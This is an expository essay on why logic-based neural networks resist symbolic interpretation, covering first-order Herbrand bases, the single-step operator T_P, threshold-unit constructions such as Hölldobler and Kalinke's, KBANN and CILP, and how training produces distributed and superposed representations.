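# Distributed representations, first-order logic and the symbolic interpretation of neural networks

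## The problem and the logic needed to state it

Artificial neural networks and formal logic are two ways of storing knowledge in a computer. Logic represents knowledge as sentences, such as the rule that every square is a rectangle, which anyone who knows the notation can read, check or replace. A neural network is a large set of simple computing elements with a number on each connection between them. Training adjusts these numbers until the network gives good answers, but afterwards it is usually impossible to point to the number that holds a particular fact. Research on neural-symbolic integration tries to combine the two approaches, so that a system can learn from raw data and people can still read what it has learned.

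Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler listed questions that the field had yet to answer in their 2004 paper *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* ("connectionism" is an older name for work with neural networks). Under one of these questions, they wrote that networks built by hand to represent propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", mostly use a local code, in which each statement has its own computing element. Ordinary training normally produces distributed codes instead, which are "very difficult to interpret in a symbolic manner". They considered the problem worse for first-order logic, which can describe objects and their properties, because its language is infinite and so "there seems to be no way at all to avoid distributed representation". The 2006 journal version has the same wording.

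They described practice when they wrote about hand-built and trained networks, and they hedged appropriately ("most often", "normally"). Their claim about first-order logic is an inference from the size of a language to the form of a code, which they gave in half a sentence without proof. The inference matters because they took distributed representation to be the main obstacle to constructing networks for first-order rules, and they expected it to hinder the extraction of such rules too.

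### The cycle the authors wanted

The goal behind the complaint was a loop that *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (Bader and Hitzler, 2005) described. An expert's rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, set a network's starting state. Training on raw data then corrects and extends them. Rules are then extracted from the trained network, and a person can inspect them, a reasoning program can use them, or a new network can start from them.

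Bader and Hitzler use TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached professional strength by playing against itself, as an example of what people lose without the last step. Its connections held strategies good enough to beat human experts, and they would have liked to have those strategies written as statements.

For propositional logic, a few systems could already take in symbolic knowledge, train on data and have knowledge extracted again, including CILP, by Artur d'Avila Garcez and colleagues. Even in the propositional case, Bader and colleagues saw a risk that training would erase the initial knowledge instead of being guided by it. For first-order logic, they knew of no extraction method. Three years later, in *The Core Method*, Bader, Hitzler and colleagues presented a network that learned a first-order program from examples, but they still called first-order extraction an open question.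 The worry about distributed codes was therefore practical, because knowledge can't be put into a network if nobody can write its code, or extracted if nobody can read it.

### Units, and two ways of being distributed

The computing elements of a network are its units, or artificial neurons. A unit receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ along its incoming connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the sum:

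a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result a is the unit's activation, which it passes on to the next units. For example, if the incoming numbers are 1 and 0.5 and their weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5. If f returns 1 for sums of at least 1 and 0 otherwise, the activation is 1. A negative weight means that activity in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's sum. Input units get their activations from outside the network, output units give its answer, and the units in between are called hidden units.

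A network holds short-term knowledge in its activations, which change with every input, and long-term knowledge in its weights, which change only in training. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) concluded in *Distributed Representations* that a pattern of activation does not exist anywhere while it is inactive. The weights allow the network to re-create it, and the same weights are used for many other patterns.

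The common definitions of "local" and "distributed" come from the same chapter. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. A distributed representation meets two conditions that are easy to confuse. Many units together represent each item (spreading), and each unit helps represent many items (sharing).

In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished spread-out representations, which he called "extended", from shared ones, which he called "superposed", in work that LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises. He argued that spreading alone is too weak to define distributed representation. On some accounts, a mental image extends over a whole area of the cortex, yet it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionist sense. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, treats sharing as the essential property of distributed representations.

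Each condition can hold without the other. Suppose three items have ten units each, and an item's ten units always switch on together. Every item is spread over many units, but no unit is shared. Losing one unit does little damage, and the code is as readable as a local one. Now suppose a single unit encodes all three items in the digits of its activation, so that 0.101 means the first and third are true and the second is false. The three items share one unit, and none is spread over several. The meaning of the 2004 claim about first-order logic depends heavily on whether a code like this second one counts as distributed.

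A single biological neuron can respond to more than one concept. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, began as a joke. The experiments that found a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also found that it responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

A distributed code can be easy to read. Olah (2023) showed this in *Distributed Representations* with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In the example, there are four colours and four shapes, so sixteen possible objects, and each unit is either on or off.

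| Code | Units needed | A red square is |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the one unit for red squares |
| Compositional | 8 | the "red" unit and the "square" unit together |
| Dense | 4 | an arbitrary pattern of on and off |

The compositional code meets both of Hinton's conditions, since a red square activates two units and the "red" unit is active for every red object. The code is easy to read, but it is ambiguous when two objects appear together, because a red circle next to a blue square activates the same four units as a blue circle next to a red square. In the dense code no unit has a meaning of its own, so a reader needs the full table of sixteen patterns. Olah calls the two strategies composition and superposition and argues that they compete for the same capacity. Researchers who study language models now use "superposition" in a related, narrower sense, for a layer that represents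 more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition in this sense as a subtype of distributed representation. The remark about difficult interpretation therefore fits some distributed codes much better than others, and knowing that a trained network's code is distributed is not enough to determine which kind it is.

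There is also an older dispute about whether distributed representations can be read symbolically at all. Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to treat distributed codes as one way of implementing symbolic schemes in a network, with some useful new properties, than as rivals to those schemes. Van Gelder argued the opposite in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic*. Bader and colleagues were presumably closer to Hinton's view, since their question about a symbolic perspective would otherwise have little point. Hinton and colleagues also had a caution about local representations. It is easier to *think* one understands a network wired by hand, but that understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

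Distributed codes have since become the norm, even among researchers who care about symbols. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Sarker and colleagues reviewed 43 neural-symbolic papers from leading conferences between 2011 and 2020. They found distributed codes in 42 and local ones in two, with one paper using both.

Single units also remain difficult to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which is why researchers have moved on to other units of analysis. But McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the internal vectors of trained networks with vectors computed from an explicit symbolic formula, and the networks'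 behaviour stayed largely the same. "Very difficult" is still accurate for interpreting one unit at a time, but it looks too strong for the vector as a whole, at least in the cases McCoy and colleagues tried.

### From propositions to ground atoms

The part of the claim about first-order logic depends on what exactly is infinite, and for that one needs the logic itself.

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, and propositional logic treats it as a single unit. Let p stand for "0 is even", q for "1 is even" and r for "1 is odd". Connectives combine these letters into statements such as "r and not q" or "if not q, then r". But nothing in the letters p and q shows that both statements concern evenness. An interpretation assigns true or false to every letter, so three letters allow 2³ = 8 interpretations and n letters allow 2ⁿ. In practice, a propositional theory uses a finite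 number of letters, which is what Bader and Hitzler mean when they call propositional logic "finitary".

First-order logic breaks a statement into parts. A predicate, such as *even* or *odd*, names a property or a relation. A constant, such as 0, names an object. A function symbol builds new names from existing ones. If s means "successor of", then s(0) names one and s(s(0)) names two. A variable, such as X, stands for any object. Constants, variables and anything built from them with function symbols are terms, and a predicate applied to terms is an atom. An atom without variables is a ground atom. For example, even(s(0)) is ground and is therefore true or false, while even(X) is neither until a term without variables replaces X.

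A logic program is a finite set of if-then rules made of atoms. This one, in a slightly shortened notation, is the running example of Bader and Hölldobler (2006), in *The Core Method*:

```
even(0).
even(s(X)) if odd(X).
odd(X)     if not even(X).
```

Three rules define the even and odd numbers: zero is even; the successor of X is even if X is odd; and X is odd if X is not even. The atom before "if" is the head of the rule, and the body comes after it. The first rule has no body, so it holds unconditionally. The other two hold for every X.

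The ground atoms of this little language begin like this:

even(0), odd(0), even(s(0)), odd(s(0)), even(s(s(0))), odd(s(s(0))), …

The list is infinite. If it were finite, some term on it would contain the most s's, and writing one more s in front of that term would give a new term and two more atoms. The new term cannot equal an old one, because in this setting a term stands only for itself, so terms with different spellings are different objects. Logicians call the set of all ground atoms of a language its Herbrand base, after Jacques Herbrand.

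The function symbol makes the base infinite. Without s, the only ground term is 0 and the base has two members, even(0) and odd(0). A language with a hundred constants, one predicate with two arguments and no function symbols has 100 × 100 = 10,000 ground atoms, and one can replace each of them with a propositional letter and proceed as in the propositional case. Bader and colleagues make this point in their chapter on the Core Method, and in 2004 they had already counted first-order logic without function symbols among the finite cases. When they write that distributed codes seem unavoidable for "first-order logic", they mean first-order logic with function symbols. The claim does not apply to databases, family trees or other domains with a fixed set of names.

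The base is infinite, but one can number its atoms. In the example, one can give the number 2n + 1 to the *even* atom with n s's in it and 2n + 2 to the *odd* atom with n s's, so that even(0) is number 1, odd(0) is number 2 and even(s(0)) is number 3. Such a numbering is a level mapping, and each atom has only finitely many atoms before it.

An interpretation is now an assignment of true or false to every atom in the base, and the usual way to write it down is as the set of the true ones. The interpretation that the programmer had in mind is

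M = {even(0), odd(s(0)), even(s(s(0))), odd(s(s(s(0)))), …}.

Unlike the atoms, the interpretations cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each amounts to an infinite sequence of yes-or-no choices, and there are as many such sequences as real numbers.

### What a program does to an interpretation

To connect a logic program P with a network, Bader and his co-authors used the single-step operator T_P, which logicians had already defined. This function takes an interpretation and returns every atom that the rules of P derive from it in one step.

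The exact definition goes through ground instances. A ground instance of a rule is what remains after one has replaced each variable in it by a term without variables, using the same term wherever the same variable occurs. An atom A belongs to T_P(I) if and only if P has a ground instance

A if B₁ and … and Bₘ and not C₁ and … and not Cₙ

in which every Bᵢ belongs to I and no Cⱼ does. "Not" therefore means no more than absence from I.

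Take the small interpretation I = {even(0)}, in which zero is even and every other atom is false, and apply T_P once.

- The fact even(0) has no conditions, so even(0) is in the result.
- The rule for even(s(X)) needs an atom odd(X) in I. There is none, so the rule yields nothing.
- The rule for odd(X) needs a term X for which even(X) is missing from I. It is missing for every term except 0, so the rule yields odd(s(0)), odd(s(s(0))), odd(s(s(s(0)))) and so on without end.

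Altogether

T_P({even(0)}) = {even(0), odd(s(0)), odd(s(s(0))), odd(s(s(s(0)))), …}.

The input I contains one atom, and the output contains infinitely many. Some of them are wrong. For instance, the output includes odd(s(s(0))), meaning that two is odd, because I does not contain even(s(s(0))). In the numbering above, atoms 1 to 4 have the truth values they have in M, and atom 5 is the first that does not. Further applications correct more of the list, starting from the front, because every rule in this program derives an atom from one with a lower number.

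Applying the operator to M gives M again, so T_P(M) = M. The first line supplies zero as an even number, the second rule derives the even numbers above zero from the odd numbers in M, and the third rule derives *odd* for exactly those terms that M does not make even. An interpretation that T_P leaves unchanged is a fixed point of T_P, and logicians take the fixed points as the intended meaning of a program.

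Requiring only that all the rules be true in an interpretation is not enough. Bader and colleagues point out that the whole Herbrand base meets this requirement. If every atom is true, then every head is true and no rule can fail, but each number is both even and odd. The operator rules this interpretation out, because applying it to the whole base returns all the *even* atoms but no *odd* atoms, since *even* is true of every term.

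T_P maps interpretations to interpretations, and a neural network maps activations to activations. If we can encode interpretations as activations, we can try to build a network that computes T_P.

### In what sense the language is infinite

Bader and colleagues blame the "infinitary nature of the underlying language". Here "infinitary" means that there are infinitely many atoms, and therefore infinitely many truth values in one interpretation. The program itself has three lines, and each atom is a finite string of symbols. Logicians also use the word in a different sense, for logics in which a single formula may be infinitely long.

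A variable is what lets a short program reach all of them. The last rule of the example stands for all of its ground instances at once:

```
odd(0)       if not even(0).
odd(s(0))    if not even(s(0)).
odd(s(s(0))) if not even(s(s(0))).
...
```

None of these lines contains a variable, so one could replace each atom with a letter and read the lines as propositional rules. The resulting program would have infinitely many rules and letters, and any finite part of it would leave out all the numbers beyond some point. Propositional logic cannot state in one line that something holds for every object.

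The first-order program has only three rules, but each interpretation it operates on is an infinite list of truth values. A network needs little room to store the rules. To compute T_P exactly, however, it must be able to hold any interpretation, which means fitting infinitely many truth values into a finite number of units. This requirement is the reason for the phrase "no way at all".

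## How a network is built with one unit per proposition

A network can represent a propositional interpretation by giving each proposition its own unit, with activation 1 for true and 0 for false. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) built a theory of the nervous system on this correspondence. They assumed that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent at any moment, so "this cell is firing" is a proposition, and the connections between cells correspond to logical relations between propositions.

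### Threshold units as connectives

A threshold unit has activation 1 if its weighted sum is at least a fixed number θ, its threshold, and 0 otherwise. In present-day notation, these settings give the basic connectives:

| Statement | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| A and not B | 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| not A | −1 | −0.5 |

For "A and B", the sum is 2 if both are true and at most 1 otherwise, so it exceeds the threshold of 1.5 only when both are true. For "not A", the sum is 0 when A is false, which is above the threshold of −0.5, and −1 when A is true, which is below it.

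The cells in the 1943 paper differed slightly in that a single active inhibitory connection blocked a cell completely, and no cell fired without input. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net of such cells without loops can compute a statement only if the statement is false whenever all its parts are false. This allows "A and not B" but rules out "not A" on its own, which is true when A is false. Plain negation requires an extra cell that is always active, used as the A in "A and not B". They also proved that nets can compute the same statements, apart from differences in timing, if inhibition only raises a cell's threshold instead of blocking the cell.

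McCulloch and Pitts demonstrated the method on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. Suppose one receptor responds to heat and another to cold, and every connection takes one time step. The "hot" cell should fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell should fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They worked through these conditions from the innermost connective outwards and gave each part a cell. Two extra cells were enough. One repeats the cold receptor's signal a step late, and the other fires when the cold has just stopped.

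### The 1994 construction

Half a century later, Hölldobler and Kalinke used threshold units to compute the single-step operator T_P of any propositional program. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, published a revised version of the construction in 2004. The atoms of a propositional program are simply its letters, and the recipe has four steps:

1. For each atom, create an input unit and an output unit, both with threshold 0.5.
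2. For each rule, create a hidden unit and connect it with weight 1 to the output unit of the rule's head.
3. Connect the input unit of every atom in the rule's body to that hidden unit, with weight −1 if "not" stands before the atom and weight 1 otherwise.
4. Set the hidden unit's threshold to l − 0.5, where l is the number of atoms in the body without "not".

The threshold in step 4 makes the hidden unit active exactly when the whole body is true. The sum reaches its maximum, l, only if every plain atom is true and every negated atom is false. Otherwise it is at most l − 1, which is below the threshold. The output unit works as an "or" and becomes active if the hidden unit of at least one rule for its atom is active.

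Bader and colleagues illustrate the propositional method with a program of three rules:

```
p.
r if p and not q.
r if q and not p.
```

It needs three input units, three output units and three hidden units, which have these settings:

| Hidden unit | Rule | Weight from p | Weight from q | Weight from r | Threshold | Sends 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | p | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | p |
| h₂ | r if p and not q | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | r |
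| h₃ | r if q and not p | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | r |

The fact p has no conditions, so h₁ has no inputs. Its sum is always 0, which is above the threshold of −0.5, so it is always active. No rule has q as its head, so the output unit for q has no inputs and stays at 0.

One pass through the network, from input to output, applies T_P once. To apply it repeatedly, Hölldobler and Kalinke connected each output unit back to the input unit for the same atom, with weight 1. The run below starts from the empty interpretation. Each hidden unit's entry gives its sum and then its activation.

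| Pass | Input (p, q, r) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output (p, q, r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | (1, 0, 0), or {p} |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 | (1, 0, 1), or {p, r} |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 | (1, 0, 1), or {p, r} |

In the first pass, only the fact p becomes true. In the second, p is true and q is false, so h₂ switches on and makes r true. Nothing changes after that, because no rule has r in its body. The network has reached {p, r}, a fixed point of T_P.

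The network reaches {p, r} from any of the eight interpretations. After one pass, p is true and q is false, and r is true after the second. From {q}, the network needs only one pass because h₃ switches on immediately.

### Why the network needs a hidden layer

A simpler network, with the inputs connected directly to the outputs, cannot implement the two rules about r. Suppose the output unit for r had weights w_p and w_q and threshold θ. With both p and q false, r must be false, so 0 < θ. With only p true, r must be true, so w_p ≥ θ, and likewise w_q ≥ θ. With both true, r must be false, so w_p + w_q < θ. But w_p and w_q are each at least θ, so their sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive.

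This is the well-known "exclusive or" problem, and it might seem to come from the negations. Hitzler and colleagues show that it doesn't, using a program that has none:

```
A if B.
A if C and D.
A if E and F.
```

The last two rules alone make a direct connection impossible. C and D together must switch A on, as must E and F, so the four weights add up to at least 2θ. But C and E together must leave A off, as must D and F, so the same weights add up to less than 2θ. A hidden layer avoids the contradiction because it checks each body separately before A adds up the results.

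A network for a program with m atoms and n rules needs 2m + n units. A pass takes two time steps, however long the program is.

### When feedback settles

A network of n threshold units has only 2ⁿ states, as Bader and Hitzler point out, so a run with feedback must eventually return to an earlier state. It then either stays in one state, as in the example, or cycles through several. The one-rule program "p if not p" produces a cycle because its unit switches on and off on alternate passes. The network for "p if p" settles, but p keeps its initial truth value, so the result depends on the starting state.

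Acyclic programs avoid both problems. A program is acyclic if one can number its atoms so that the head of every rule has a higher number than each atom in its body. In the example, p and q can have number 1 and r can have number 2. Rules for atoms with number 1 can't have any conditions, so these atoms have their final values after one pass. Atoms with number 2 depend only on those, so they have their final values after two passes, and so on. The network therefore always settles into the same state, whatever state it starts in.

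Acyclicity is sufficient but not necessary for the network to reach the same stable state from every start. In the program "p if p and q", p depends on itself, yet the network always ends with both atoms false, because q turns off after the first pass and p turns off by the second. Hitzler and colleagues show that a network reaches the same stable state from every start if and only if there is a measure of distance between interpretations under which applying T_P to any two of them shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed factor.

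The network can take many passes to settle. In a program with the fact A₁ and the rules "A₂ if A₁", "A₃ if A₂" and so on up to Aₙ, each pass makes only one more atom true. Although the network applies all the rules in parallel, it needs n passes starting from the empty interpretation, so it has no real advantage over an ordinary computer on such a program.

### Smooth units, so that the network can learn

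Threshold units made the proofs easy but the network hard to train. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error. With threshold units, a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so the calculation can't show which way to adjust the weight. Replacing the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises gradually, solved this problem.

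*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that combines rules about a subject with classified examples. In an early application to DNA, *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) started from roughly correct rules for recognising splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The rules were translated into a network and then corrected by training it on examples. According to Bader and colleagues, networks that start from such rules do better than both hand-built classifiers and classifiers trained only on examples.

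Unlike the 1994 construction, KBANN handles chains of rules without feedback. It uses several hidden layers, so the conclusion of one rule can feed into a rule further up. This works only for acyclic programs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, observe that the translation had never been proved sound, and they prove it for a simplified version with on-off units and rules without negation. Conversely, every feed-forward network of on-off units with positive weights corresponds to some acyclic program without negation. The soundness proof doesn't cover the smooth units that KBANN trained.

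CILP kept the single hidden layer and the feedback loop of the 1994 construction, and it accepts negation and cyclic programs. Its guarantee holds only if T_P reaches a fixed point, which may not happen when the program is cyclic. Bader and colleagues add that CILP removed KBANN's limits on the number of conditions in a rule and the number of rules with the same head.

Those limits presumably come from the smooth units. A sigmoid never quite reaches its lowest value, so a false proposition leaves a little activation behind, and many such remainders can add up to a wrong answer. In CILP, activations lie between −1 and 1. An atom is true if its activation is above some value T, false if it is below −T, and unknown in between. A worst-case calculation shows how large T has to be. Take a rule with k conditions, whose weights are 1 or −1 as before. If every condition holds, the sum is more than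 kT. If one of them is false, the sum is largest when the others contribute 1 each and the false one contributes almost −T, which gives k − 1 − T. A threshold can separate the two cases if

kT > k − 1 − T, and therefore if T > (k − 1)/(k + 1).

A rule with two conditions needs T above 1/3, and a rule with ten needs T above 9/11, or about 0.82. The same bound applies to an output unit that receives k rules. For every k, some T below 1 satisfies the bound, and multiplying all the weights by a large enough number makes the sigmoid steep enough to push activations past that T. A rule can therefore have any number of conditions, but as rules get longer, the bands for "true" and "false" at the ends of the range get narrower.

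### Addresses for atoms and rules

Before training, anyone with the list of labels can interpret these networks. Each atom has its own input and output unit, and in the 1994 construction and in CILP each rule has its own hidden unit. The signs of the hidden unit's incoming weights give the rule's conditions, and its outgoing connection gives the conclusion. Removing h₂ deletes "r if p and not q" from the example and leaves every other rule unchanged.

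The network does not contain the labels. Swapping the names p and q would make the same weights represent a program in which q is the fact. Someone given only the numbers could work out that one atom is always true and that another is true when exactly one of the remaining two is, but not what any of them is about. The designer has to tell them which unit stands for which proposition.

A network can also behave correctly without having a hidden unit for each rule. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that any given expression has indefinitely many different nets. For example, we can replace h₂ with a unit for "p or q" and h₃ with a unit for "p and q", and let the second unit inhibit r with weight −1. Then r is still true when exactly one of p and q is, and the network computes the same T_P. Each atom still has its units, but no hidden unit corresponds to either of the programmer's rules for r. Training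 depends only on outputs, so it doesn't favour the original arrangement.

### What it means to encode a knowledge base

If different networks can represent the same program, the definition of "represent" can't depend on how a network is wired. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose a definition with three parts. An encoding function i maps each state x of the network's visible units to the set of interpretations that the state leaves possible. The set X_inf contains the states that the network keeps returning to or approaching in the long run. An aggregation function, in practice union or intersection, combines the sets of interpretations for all states in X_inf into one set, M_N.

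Let L be a knowledge base, meaning a set of sentences, and let M_L be the set of its models, the interpretations that make L true. The network is a *neural model* of L if M_N is not empty and M_N ⊆ M_L. It is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, the following holds for every knowledge base L′:

L entails L′ if and only if M_N ⊆ M_L′.

The extra condition means that any statement true in every interpretation in M_N also follows from L. Suppose L consists of the single statement that A and B have the same truth value. A network that always settles with both true is a neural model of L, but it isn't a semantic encoding, because A is true in its only interpretation but doesn't follow from L. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a two-unit network that does encode L. It alternates forever between "both true" and "both false", and these two interpretations together make up M_L.

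The three-rule program fits the definition. Its network has one long-run state, (1, 0, 1), which i maps to {p, r}. In this framework, the models of a logic program are the fixed points of T_P, so {p, r} is also the program's only model.

All of this uses a local code, but the definition also allows distributed codes, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez treat local ones as a special case. One of their examples has four constants, a, b, c and d, and two predicates, R₁ and R₂, giving eight ground atoms. In the knowledge base, R₁ and R₂ hold of the same objects, and R₁ holds of a, b and c but not of d. The network has only four units. Units x₁ and x₂ encode a constant in binary, with a as 11, b as 10, c as 01 and d as 00. Units y₁ and y₂ give the truth values of R₁ and R₂ for that constant. The state (1, 0, 1, 1) means that R₁(b) and R₂(b) are true, and leaves the other six atoms open. The network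 sets both y₁ and y₂ to "x₁ or x₂", which is true for every constant except d. Its long-run states are the four that pair each constant with the correct truth values, and only one interpretation is compatible with all four.

No atom in this network has its own unit. R₁(b) involves x₁, x₂ and y₁, and y₁ takes part in R₁ for all four constants, so the code is spread over several units and shared between atoms. It is still easy to read with the key, but each state describes only one object, so a reader has to combine four states to recover the whole interpretation.

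How much the definition rules out depends on the restrictions on i. Without any, a network with a single stable state encodes every knowledge base that has a model, because i can map that state to the set of all the knowledge base's models. The network then satisfies the formal definition even though all the knowledge is in i. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with Putnam's argument that, under a suitable mapping, every physical system implements every automaton. They therefore assume that i preserves some of the structure of the logic, but they don't specify how much because that depends on the logic and the network.

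## Why training spreads a proposition over many units

Training reduces a network's loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so a trained network will not end up with a separate unit for each proposition unless that happens to reduce the loss or the training procedure requires it.

### The same outputs from mixed units

The simplest case is a hidden layer whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Let x be the list of input activations, and let the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights into and out of the hidden layer. The hidden activations are then h = W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning any linear mixing of the hidden activations that a second matrix R⁻¹ can undo. Replace W₁ with RW₁, and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹. The output becomes

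(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before for every input. The loss is therefore the same too, although the hidden activations have changed from h to Rh.

Suppose one hidden unit's activation is the truth value of p and another's is the truth value of q. One choice of R changes these activations to p − q and p + q. The next layer can still recover p as half the sum of the new activations and q as half their difference. But both units now help represent each proposition, and each unit helps represent both propositions, so the code meets both of Hinton's conditions for a distributed representation. Only matrices that reorder or rescale the units keep one proposition per unit. They are a vanishingly small fraction of all invertible matrices, and training from random starting weights is very unlikely to arrive at one.

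Most practical networks have nonlinear units, which restrict this freedom. A common choice is the rectifier, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If p is false and q is true, then p − q is −1, the rectifier turns it into 0, and the next layer calculates p as ½ instead of 0. Whatever the weights are, one can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, and leave the network's output unchanged, but neither change mixes propositions.

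The restriction has a measurable effect in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They contain blocks in which a linear map feeds a large set of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second linear map produces the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden units with the output coordinates in Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units, or circuits, that could make a verb agree with its subject while everything outside the circuit stayed at its average activation. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, which can mix freely because no nonlinear function acts on each one. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 hidden units gave near-perfect results, which is a small part of the model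 but far more than a single unit for "the subject is plural".

Rectifiers don't force a local code, because a mixed code can keep their inputs from going negative. In the example, adding a constant 1 to the first unit's sum makes the two sums p − q + 1 and p + q. Neither is negative for any of the four combinations of truth values, so the rectifier leaves both unchanged. The mixed code then works in all four cases, and the next layer only has to correct for the constant.

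Mixing can also arise by accident. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough units to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes led several features towards the same unit, and a penalty meant to make activations sparse could then keep them there.

### More features than units

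A network may also represent more features than it has units by storing them in superposition, as directions that overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2016 onwards on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network.

Suppose a layer with two units must represent three features, each either on (1) or off (0). Each feature is assigned a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying a rectifier.

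| Active features | Activations | Readouts | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel, so no readout of any kind can distinguish this state from the one in which every feature is off.

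Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Let each feature be on with probability p, independently of the others, and let the error be the sum of the squared differences. A network that gives two features their own units and always reports the third as off has an expected error of p. In the shared arrangement, two active features cost 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and three cost 3, so the expected error is

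0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

For p = 0.1, the error is 0.0165 with sharing and 0.1 for the other network. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below about 0.46. If the other network uses the best constant guess for its missing feature instead of reporting it as off, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only for p below 1/3.

This result depends on the rectifier. Without it, a single active feature produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the others, and the expected error is 1.5p + 1.5p², which for every p is worse than ignoring a feature. The rectifier removes the errors on inactive features and leaves only those on active ones, which multiplies the expected error by p.

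Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case, in which a single unit stores two features with weights 1 and −1. As the features become rarer, rectified readouts recover nearly all the variation in both, but a linear readout never explains more than half of it. A poor linear readout therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

Sparse features suit natural data well because any one sentence or image contains only a few of the things it could contain. They suit logic less well, because a network that has to compute T_P correctly for all 2ⁿ interpretations of n propositions can't rely on most of the propositions being false.

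Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training produces such arrangements by itself. Their small networks compressed a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstructed the list through rectifiers. With five features and two units, a network trained on features that were often active stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. Across the experiments, the directions often formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

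Later calculations showed how much the outcome depends on the details of the model. In a comment on the 2022 work, Tom McGrath solved the case of two features and one unit exactly and found a further outcome, in which both features get nearly the same weight and the readout mixes them up. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose model Shi and colleagues review, showed that with a simpler loss, sharing a unit lowers the loss only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. An on-off feature measured from its mean meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%. The rectified example above has a different threshold because its loss and readout are different.

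### How many features fit

The number of features a layer can store depends on how the next layer reads them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered m features, of which at most k are active at once, and asked how many units a layer needs if its activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. If any decoding procedure is allowed, older results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that on the order of k log(m/k) units are enough. Garg and colleagues required a linear readout, in which a fixed weighted sum of the activations gives each feature's value to within a small fixed error. They proved that this takes at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) units, and that on the order of k² log m are enough.

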